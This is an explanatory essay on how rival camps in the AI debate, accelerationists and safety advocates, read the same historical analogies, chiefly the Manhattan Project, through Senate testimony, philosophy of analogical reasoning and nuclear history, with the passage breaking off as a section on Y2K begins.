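# How rival camps in the AI debate draw opposite conclusions from the same historical analogies

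## What a historical analogy claims, and who argues from these four

In the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), people who want the technology built faster and people who want it slowed or stopped both argue by analogy from earlier inventions and scares, often the same ones. Four come up repeatedly. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Y2K was the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 turned into 2000. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, biologists agreed on safety rules for splicing together DNA from different organisms, after a voluntary pause in some of those experiments. The printing press with movable type spread across Europe from the 1450s.

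Each of these four analogies has at least two readings. The Manhattan Project can be read as a reason to win a race or a reason not to start one. Y2K can be read as a disaster that programmers prevented or as a false alarm, and Asilomar as a pause that worked or one that nobody needed. People also disagree about whether the spread of the printing press did more damage than the attempts to ban it.

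### An exchange in the Senate

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on AI. One was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Senator Josh Hawley opened by asking whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and led to greater liberty, or more like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". According to the hearing's official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman told the senators that AI could be "a printing press moment", and that everyone would have to work together to make it one.

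Senator Lindsey Graham then returned to Hawley's comparison with the atomic bomb and drew a different lesson from it. He granted that the bomb had put a cloud over humanity, but said that nuclear power might help with climate change, and that nobody in America can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted AI to require a licence too, and Altman agreed. Altman had already cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for some kind of global standard.

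So both the warning and the model for a remedy came from the nuclear age. This was not yet a clash of camps, because Hawley and Graham were not opponents that morning, and a bomb is a rather different basis for an argument than a licensed power station.

Altman and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, drew opposite conclusions from history about jobs. Altman described the past as "one long technological revolution", in which better tools kept freeing people for more ambitious work, and he expected AI to lead to better jobs too. Marcus agreed that new technologies had always brought new professions, but said "I think this one's going to be different", because artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. They disagreed about whether the process that created new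 work before would do so again, though neither disputed the other's facts about the past.

### The parts of the argument

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an argument from analogy as having two premises. The first is that one case, S, resembles another, T, in certain known respects. The second is that S has some further feature, Q. The conclusion is that T also has Q, or something like it. The premises never make the conclusion certain, and their support for it can be strong or close to nothing.

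Graham's case for licensing has all the important parts of a historical analogy. The *source case*, the past event or technology he argued from, was nuclear power. The *target*, what he wanted to draw a conclusion about, was AI. The *mapping* is the set of correspondences between the source case and the target. Here, reactors correspond to AI models, the utilities that run them to AI companies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to an agency that did not yet exist. The *causal link* is whatever produced the outcome in the source case. Graham more or less said that a company that can lose its licence, and so "be taken out of business", has an incentive to do things properly. The *projected conclusion* is that AI companies under the same threat would take the same care.

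Hawley's question, by contrast, contains a source case, a target and little else. He did not explain why the press led to liberty, so nobody in the room could check whether AI has the features responsible. He did say that the answer "has not yet been written", so he was not making a forecast.

Whoever draws an analogy chooses the mapping, and that choice can change the conclusion. The same subcommittee met again in July 2023, and the record of that hearing, published under the same short title as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows its chair, Richard Blumenthal, comparing the Manhattan Project to the task of controlling AI. Americans had built the bomb and put a man on the moon when many thought such things impossible, he said, "so, we know how to do big things", and controlling AI was the next big thing. Someone who wants a crash programme to build AI can use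 the same source case and the same causal link (money, talent and urgency achieve the improbable) and only has to match the bomb with building AI instead of controlling it.

Any two cases differ in many ways, so a difference refutes an analogy only if it is a *critical difference*, one that breaks the causal link the argument relies on. In the May hearing, Senator Richard Durbin set the nuclear examples aside because the American government had been involved in nuclear work "from day one", whereas AI does not necessarily stop at a border. Whether that hurts Graham's argument depends on why licensing works. If it works because companies fear closure, it hardly matters who started the industry. But if it works because the state has always known who holds the uranium, Durbin had found a critical difference. Marcus claimed to have found one in Altman's argument about jobs.

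### Hesse's distinction, on a painkiller

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced the vocabulary for this way of thinking in 1966. She distinguished *horizontal* relations, the similarities and differences between the source case and the target, from *vertical* relations, such as the causal link, which connect features within each case.

A case from pharmacology shows why she needed both. In the 1930s a researcher named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which observers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also have morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

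| Morphine (source case) | Meperidine (target), before the tests | Type of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Has a certain chemical structure | Has a similar structure | Positive |
| Curls a mouse's tail into an S | Does the same | Positive |
| Comes from the opium poppy | Comes from a laboratory | Negative |
| Relieves pain | Nobody knows | Neutral |

The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities, the *negative analogy* the set of known differences, and the *neutral analogy* whatever is known of the source case but not yet established in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits these terms, which predate Hesse's book, to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. All three run horizontally, across the rows. Schaumann's guess also required a connection down the first column, between how morphine curls the tail and how it relieves pain. If the two effects had been unrelated, the curled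 tail would have given no reason to expect pain relief. The most obvious difference, that one drug came from a poppy and the other from a laboratory, did not weaken the analogy because a molecule's origin plays no part in that connection.

John Stuart Mill came close to judging analogies by counting similarities alone, without the vertical part. He held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The difficulty is deciding which resemblances are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do too. Philosophers have never managed to write a general rule that accepts good analogies and rejects ones like this. Later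 criteria, such as those of the philosopher Paul Bartha, test the link inside the source case instead of adding up resemblances.

Two of Hesse's requirements bear directly on arguments from history. The vertical relations should be causal, and the known differences should not include anything essential to the causal story in the source case. The first requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from the colour of its light to its sulphurous smell. Because pointed metal attracted the fluid, he predicted that it would also attract lightning. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve similarities and the attraction to pointed metal.

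But Franklin's next sentence was "Let the experiment be made," and Schaumann could test his analogy on rats and rabbits. A senator deciding whether to license AI cannot rerun the twentieth century without the licensing. An argument from the Manhattan Project or Asilomar therefore has to depend much more on its causal story, which is usually a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had people acted differently.

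### Explaining, suggesting, justifying

People use analogies for at least three purposes, and an analogy that works well for one can be useless for another.

The most modest use of an analogy is to explain. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) mentions that analogies are often useful in teaching. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used one this way in July 2023, when he told senators that humanity had treated an early warning about AI like an email from approaching aliens and had sent back an out-of-office reply. The comparison makes it easier to see what he thinks has gone wrong, but it isn't evidence for his view.

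An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis worth investigating. Darwin defended his theory this way in a letter of May 1860, the year after *On the Origin of Species* came out. He argued that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree" probable in itself. He thought this was reason enough to test whether it explained many facts, and he believed it did. Such suggestions can also mislead for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating string or fork. Quantum theory eventually explained those spectra in an entirely different way.

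The demanding use of an analogy is to justify a conclusion, and some analogies do this much better than others. In a strong case, engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. A weak case is the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's argument, made in 1785, that other planets might have inhabitants since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Two later logicians disagreed about it. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible", given how little it concluded, while Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about what life on a planet requires.

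Much of the confusion in arguments about AI comes, I would guess most observers agree, from sliding between these jobs.

The biologists' pause before Asilomar is a good reason to ask who would have to agree to a pause in AI for it to hold. But the fact that biologists agreed to pause in 1974 does not by itself make it likely that AI companies would.

### How much a piece of evidence counts

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 morphine-like painkillers make a mouse's tail curl, and only 3 in 100 other compounds do. The ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Someone who put the odds that meperidine was such a painkiller at 1 to 30 before seeing the tail curl should put them at 1 to 1 afterward.

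If the evidence is instead that meperidine is a white powder, the likelihood ratio is about 1, because drugs that relieve pain are about as likely to be white powders as drugs that don't. The odds therefore barely change. Likewise, if a past outcome was just as likely whether or not a precaution worked, it is no evidence about whether the precaution worked.

### The camps

An *accelerationist*, broadly, is anyone who argues that developers should build AI faster or under fewer restraints, including many people who wouldn't call themselves one. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, belongs here mainly because he defends open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He often cites the printing press. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he answered a question about misuse by pointing out that people with nefarious intent had used the press too. According to French Tech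 Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference that companies like Anthropic, a rival AI developer, were lobbying to outlaw open source, and he compared such resistance to the Catholic Church's and the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the press. He raised the press again in his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed with approval in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

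A *safety advocate* is anyone who argues that severe risks from advanced AI justify slowing, pausing or strictly regulating it. Examples include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems. In the July hearing, Bengio asked for licences and for research on defences against "rogue AIs", and he urged governments to stop the release of more large pretrained models, as the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded. Safety advocates also argue from history. When Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in 2023, Tegmark traced the growing power of weapons from sticks to guns to bombs, while LeCun listed old warnings about new technologies that had come to nothing. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post about the event, thought that both men were using rules of thumb and could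 hardly avoid it on such a speculative subject.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, fit neither label. In their *normal-technology view*, AI will spread through society, and people will manage it, much as happened with electricity and the internet.

These labels are coarse, and people move between them. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licences. Two years later, at another Senate hearing, "Winning the AI Race", he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift in posture.

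Some leading developers also hold both positions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the senators in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In the same statement, he said he was proud to have launched a new model that month and asked the government to protect America's lead in AI. He considered these positions compatible because a secure lead would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies.

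## The Manhattan Project: an argument for racing and an argument for restraint

Amodei's case for a secure lead has a precedent in a 1940 memorandum. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in exile in Birmingham, told the British government that an atomic bomb was practical. They doubted that Britain would want to use one, since it would kill large numbers of civilians. But they warned that Germany might be developing the same weapon, and that the best response would then be to threaten to use a similar bomb. They therefore advised Britain to start work as soon as possible. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), dates the British programme from this memorandum.

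The American effort took longer to get going. For three years a badly run committee in Washington spent $15 million, and its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. The Manhattan Project proper began in September 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Over the next three years the government spent $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much as before, and the project employed almost one in a thousand Americans at its peak. In August 1945 American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. According to Ord, the first killed 140,000 people within five months, and the second about 60% as many.

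### The case for racing

People who cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to race usually claim both that a hostile power may build the technology first and that a government can build it quickly if it puts enough money and talent into one effort.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opened its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) by asking lawmakers to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It wanted the government to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

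In the last week of February 2025, the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, toured the laboratories that the Manhattan Project left behind. In Los Alamos, he spoke to reporters outside the old house of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb's design there. According to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, Wright said that the project had come together in two and a half years, ended the war, saved tens of thousands of American lives and set the country up to win the Cold War. He said that coming second in AI would be "equally harrowing". That Friday he spoke at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project had enriched its uranium. A photograph in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* shows Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, standing beside him. Wright announced that "Manhattan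 Project 2" had begun and, according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, added that it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race".

In November 2025, President Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build an AI platform for scientific research. The order's opening section, which a commenter reposted at Moon of Alabama (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

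Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within the decade. He thought that even a short lead could be militarily decisive and that the AI companies were too careless to keep their secrets from China, and he predicted that the US government would end up running its own project. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, addressed engineers in a 2023 New York Times essay. He called the present "our Oppenheimer moment" and argued that they should build AI weapons despite their doubts, because America's adversaries would not stop to debate the matter.

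The record supports the claim about concentrated effort fairly well. All five major powers of the Second World War worked on the bomb, which Ord sees as something of a natural experiment, and only the United States, the one that committed itself fully, had a weapon by the end. The Americans didn't know which method of separating uranium would work, or whether plutonium would be easier, but full commitment let them fund all the candidates in parallel.

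But money wasn't enough, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Ord thinks Germany's main handicap was a lack of exceptional scientists, because Nazi policy had driven so many out. Fourteen past or future Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry emigrated shortly after Hitler came to power, and exiled scientists helped the Allied programmes excel. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) also emphasizes people. It argues that China is now applying the project's real lessons about talent and steady research funding, while America risks forgetting them.

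Wright's history is also simpler than the evidence supports. Soviet forces attacked the Japanese in Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and Ord thinks it is unclear whether that invasion alone would have made Japan surrender.

### The case for restraint

Safety advocates tell the story of the same scientists, with more attention to what they failed to prevent.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and saw at once that it might make a bomb possible. He gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939, fearing a German bomb, he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to alert President Roosevelt. But in July 1945, he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first telling the Japanese the full terms of surrender and giving them a chance to accept. James Byrnes, soon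 to be secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. Leslie Groves, the project's director, fired many of the people who had signed it. Szilard recalled that Byrnes had told him at an earlier meeting that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the project.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 once he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project, but hardly anyone followed him.

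The scientists had also considered whether a test might end the world. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans, which could spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than taking that risk. Further calculations persuaded Teller and the others that this could not happen and had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so conservative.

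An accelerationist can reasonably take this as a case of builders who checked their own work and got it right. Ord gives them credit for checking but objects to the conditions. A few people settled a question that concerned everyone, wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and they badly wanted the bomb to work. He compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the blast. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

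Americans developed safety standards despite their rivalry with the Soviet Union. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis during the arms race. It criticizes people who now cite a supposed arms race with China as a reason to abandon such methods.

The failure of international control is the hardest part of the story for anyone who hopes to build first and negotiate afterwards. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and make the Soviets partners in a new system of control. Roosevelt liked the idea and sent Bohr to Churchill, who rejected it outright.

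Two years later the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Baruch Plan an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come before the controls, and it would not give up its veto. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

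A safety advocate can say that the Baruch Plan came too late, after one side had used the bomb and the other was already hurrying to build its own. An accelerationist can answer that Stalin would never have let inspectors in, so a lead was the only protection available. Both arguments rest on counterfactuals about what Stalin would have accepted, and the 1946 vote is consistent with either. The dispute over who had to act first applies to AI with less guesswork, because an American and Chinese agreement to slow down would also have to settle who stops first and how the other side would know.

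Many people at the leading AI companies think that superintelligence might destroy civilisation. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) looks for reasons why people build such things in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. One reason is that the scientists believed nobody could stop a discovery. Another is fear of the enemy. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to make the bomb, and he took sleeping pills every night for the next 28 years. States also wanted the weapon as a mark of power, and some people who understood the danger couldn't quite believe in it. Tallarita admits that he is like this about AI, which he has worried about since 2015 without changing his life in any meaningful way. He thinks that if superintelligence is possible,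 somebody will very probably build it, and he doesn't end by calling for a stop. He also grants that the bomb may have made another world war less likely.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the project, that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a matching responsibility. These two cautionary readings are difficult to reconcile, since it is hard to blame people for something inevitable.

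Ord's history suggests that the idea of the bomb was close to inevitable, but that a finished bomb by August 1945 was much less certain. News of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, came out in January 1939, and three physicists independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing it. But Ord thinks individuals such as Oliphant may have moved the date of the finished bomb by a year or more. Most of that influence went into getting the bomb built. Once the government had committed itself, the scientists who tried to change its course achieved very little.

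### Critics of the comparison

Some scholars think neither camp should use the Manhattan Project as an analogy. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, objected to calls for a crash programme to build AI. They argued that by 1942 physicists had already done the hard science, leaving a clear engineering problem. The flight of scientists from Europe had put an unusual share of the world's experts in one country, and the war allowed the government to conscript them. The government also spent on a scale that states rarely manage in peacetime, and fear of Hitler kept everyone working. In their view, none of these conditions properly applied to AI.

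Their claim that no single AI initiative came near the Manhattan Project's cost, about $30 billion in today's money, is now out of date. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* reports that investors have since promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

Martin and Halina warned that a crash programme is a risky investment when nobody understands the principles involved, as nobody did with intelligence. Developers have since made rapid progress without that understanding. This weakens the warning as advice to investors, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who takes comfort from the story of the burning atmosphere. Teller's colleagues could calculate whether a bomb would set it alight because they had a theory of nuclear reactions, and AI developers have no comparable theory.

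Martin and Halina accepted one real similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI development, and it favours restraint. The builders of the bomb lost control of how others used it. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago warned of an arms race and of the difficulty of international control, and urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina took a position close to the normal-technology view and suggested that a better comparison for AI is the electrical grid, which spread piecemeal through private companies and needed regulation before it could work at a large scale.

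In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over other analogies for AI. She accepts one part of it. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a warhead does its damage within the hour, whereas a model does it later, through whoever chooses to misuse it. She cites two other experts who found nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such a capability. Gibbons is still concerned about AI, and wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats.

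In his Financial Times column of 2 October 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze denied that the AI race is a rerun of the Manhattan Project. In a newsletter post the next day, *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) explained that he distrusts such analogies because they console people. In his view, people reach for stories whose endings they can live with, so they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. He thinks the present differs in its political economy, and sees "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" in place of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls".

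The charge of offering consolation fits Wright, whose version of the story ends in victory. It is less fair to people who cite the Manhattan Project as a warning, because they usually mention Hiroshima. The other objections and both readings depend on facts about the 1940s.

### Was Germany racing?

Germany had a head start. Its war office set up a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939, and by July 1940 its physicists had worked out that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they got an experimental reactor to produce a surplus of neutrons, three months before the Americans did.

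Then the work stalled. German scientists had concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies kept sabotaging. They also had an accident with a prototype reactor, and they never pressed their government for a very large programme. When the war ended, they had not achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

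The Allies were late to learn how far Germany was from a bomb, partly because they hardly looked. The German threat was a main reason for both the British and the American programmes, and Ord is surprised at how little either country spied on the Germans. After the Normandy landings, the Americans sent agents ahead of their own troops to investigate. In November 1944 these agents found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Rotblat left the project because of this news. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original motive, as Klare (2025) writes, but the leaders of Los Alamos responded by speeding up the work. Klare also calls this an "Oppenheimer moment", but he means it as an accusation, whereas Karp used the phrase as a call to duty.

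According to an earlier article in Common Dreams, the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project gathered pace. This is true in hindsight, but nobody in Washington could have known it in 1942. Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to make sure Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. But signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme. After the war, Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

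The fear that launched the project was reasonable but mistaken. Anyone who cites 1942 as a reason to race China needs to keep checking what China is doing and have some idea of what would happen if the findings were reassuring. The same facts weaken the case of a safety advocate who thinks the scientists should have refused at the outset. They are much better evidence for the narrower complaint that nobody in charge had a plan for stopping once the reason for the project disappeared.

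Americans are in a better position than Groves was to judge whether a rival is racing, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. But these tests can't show what the Chinese government intends. American fears of losing date from 2017, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026), who question how real the race is, write that these fears flared up again in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that Senator Chuck Schumer said people were calling AI's "Sputnik moment". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

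Germany may also be the wrong comparison for China. Liu and Widder wrote in the week when Presidents Trump and Xi were due to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen. Roosevelt had no such channel to Hitler, but he did have one to Stalin, who was an ally and a likely future opponent, and who was already receiving many stolen documents. If China today resembles either rival, the Soviet Union of 1944 looks closer, and that is the case Bohr's proposal addressed.

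Frisch and Peierls had asked only for a counter-threat, which requires a country to have its bomb soon enough, not necessarily first. The Soviet Union got its deterrent despite building its bomb four years after the United States. Amodei hopes that America and its allies can permanently keep the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet collapse, a future he calls an "eternal 1991". AI Frontiers quotes the phrase and argues that this future is a mirage. It says that racing for a technology able to upend the military balance would leave the United States less secure, which it calls the Manhattan Trap.

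The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilising. He pointed out that the only country ever to drop atomic bombs on an enemy did so while no other country had any. The blog Continuations argued that several AI systems are safer than one because cooperative systems can help to deal with hostile ones, and then similarly used the bomb's history to argue against Aschenbrenner.

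The end of the American nuclear monopoly matters less to the case for racing if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead in superintelligence could become decisive within months. The United States needed years to build enough bombs to dominate anyone, and the Soviet Union used that time to build its own. A rival in AI would not have that long. But then the Manhattan Project would no longer be evidence for racing, and the argument would have to rest on claims about AI alone.

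### Did the secrets hold?

They failed against the Soviet Union. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, noted that the latest batch of papers from his country's spies came to about 3,000 pages. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the neglected British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first learned of its contents. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The usual estimate, which Ord repeats, is that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Without the spies, America's four-year lead might have been five or six years.

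Some of the secrecy gave the Soviets clues. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when prominent physicists' names began to disappear from the journals. After Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a problem called reactor poisoning from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, found the gap and realised the subject must be important.

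Secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany, though even that is uncertain. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite was suitable for reactors, and the Germans never corrected their own error about it. Ord, who refers readers to Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard's campaign, thinks this probably kept them dependent on Norwegian heavy water. But Soviet physicists had published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team refused Szilard's pleas to keep quiet, and a week after their second paper on the chain reaction the German authorities held their first secret meeting about fission.

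This record is a problem for accelerationists because a country that races ahead also helps its rival when its secrets leak. Ord estimates that even with security as good as Los Alamos's, a developer's key ideas would leak within two months to two years. He concludes that nobody should plan to build powerful AI first and then use the lead to make it safe, because there might be almost no lead. That counts against Amodei's "breathing room" unless his company and its competitors can keep secrets better than Groves did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) doubts that they can. It describes AI developers as "unable, for cultural and economic reasons" to adopt the security that superintelligence demands, and it calls for heavy investment in protection now because nobody can add it at the last minute. This is a coherent reply, but it amounts to saying that the United States should race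 only after it achieves better security than the Manhattan Project did.

The spies give safety advocates an argument for Bohr's plan, which looks better in retrospect because Churchill was protecting secrets that Stalin already had. Ord cautions, though, that nobody knows whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War. Szilard's experience in Paris is discouraging for anyone who wants laboratories to withhold dangerous results voluntarily, because one refusal was enough to undo the effort.

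### A weapon and a product

When the first test bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, everyone who had worked on it knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina doubt that AI researchers could ever be so sure, because researchers don't agree on how to recognise general intelligence. Without an agreed test, it is difficult to say what winning the race would mean.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI increases by degrees, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even one crude bomb changes its position in the world.

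The contrast is probably too sharp, because the bomb was gradual by one measure as well. Ord, relying partly on an earlier study by Grace, reports that plutonium is about two million times as powerful, weight for weight, as the best explosive before it. Explosive power per dollar made no such leap, and a plutonium bomb probably still cost more than the same blast in TNT. Unit cost didn't matter to Japan's leaders, who were reacting to a terrifying new weapon. Still, the example is a reason not to decide whether AI will arrive suddenly by picking a convenient measure.

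The difference in ownership is more serious. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary who wants his old department to do more on AI, concedes that the main actors, investments and intellectual property are all in the private sector. Critics of the Genesis Mission stress this difference. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* contrasts the Manhattan Project, which built a government-owned bomb for a war Congress had declared, with Genesis, which relies on private partners under commercial terms that remain unsettled. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes the American state as having sunk from owner to "mere tenant".

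The important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development is who controls the result, not whether private companies are involved. DuPont and Chrysler worked on the Manhattan Project as contractors, and the 2024 recommendation to Congress also involves paying companies. DuPont could not sell plutonium to the public, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. Concentrated spending may well produce powerful AI, just as it produced the bomb. But the argument for racing also requires the winner to keep what it has built, and commercial AI lacks the control over distribution that allowed this in the 1940s.

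Publicity is another problem. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets of the war was that an atomic bomb could work. Governments had been reluctant to commit so much to an unproven idea, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. Whenever an AI company releases a better model, it similarly shows its competitors that such a model is possible.

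The difference also weakens the nuclear-style controls that many safety advocates want. The international authority Baruch proposed would have had mines and factories to inspect. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but that control could not have lasted, because low-grade ore is so common. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might monitor large data centres while developers are still training a model, but inspections could not contain the model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

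Stopping AI development would also cost more than stopping the Manhattan Project would have. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Byrnes worried about explaining to Congress the two billion dollars already spent, but that was public money, and nobody expected the bomb to turn a profit. Stargate's investors have promised at least three times as much, adjusted for inflation, and they expect a return.

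## Y2K: a disaster prevented or a false alarm

People still disagree about whether Y2K was a serious danger, because governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and then very little went wrong.

The Y2K fault arose because computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, programmers expected the problem to go away as owners replaced their machines and software. But much of the old software was still running in the 1990s.

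A program that calculates ages by subtracting one two-digit year from another is right only when both years are in the same century. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but her birth year was recorded as "88", and 92 minus 88 is 4. Martyn Thomas, a professor of software engineering who had led teams of Y2K consultants, told this story in a lecture. The LessWrong post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* quotes the lecture at length.

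Programmers could fix the problem by storing years as four digits. Where memory was too tight for that, they could have a program treat 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s, according to The Conversation. Finding every date was the hard part, since a typical accounting program had hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

### What people feared, spent and found broken

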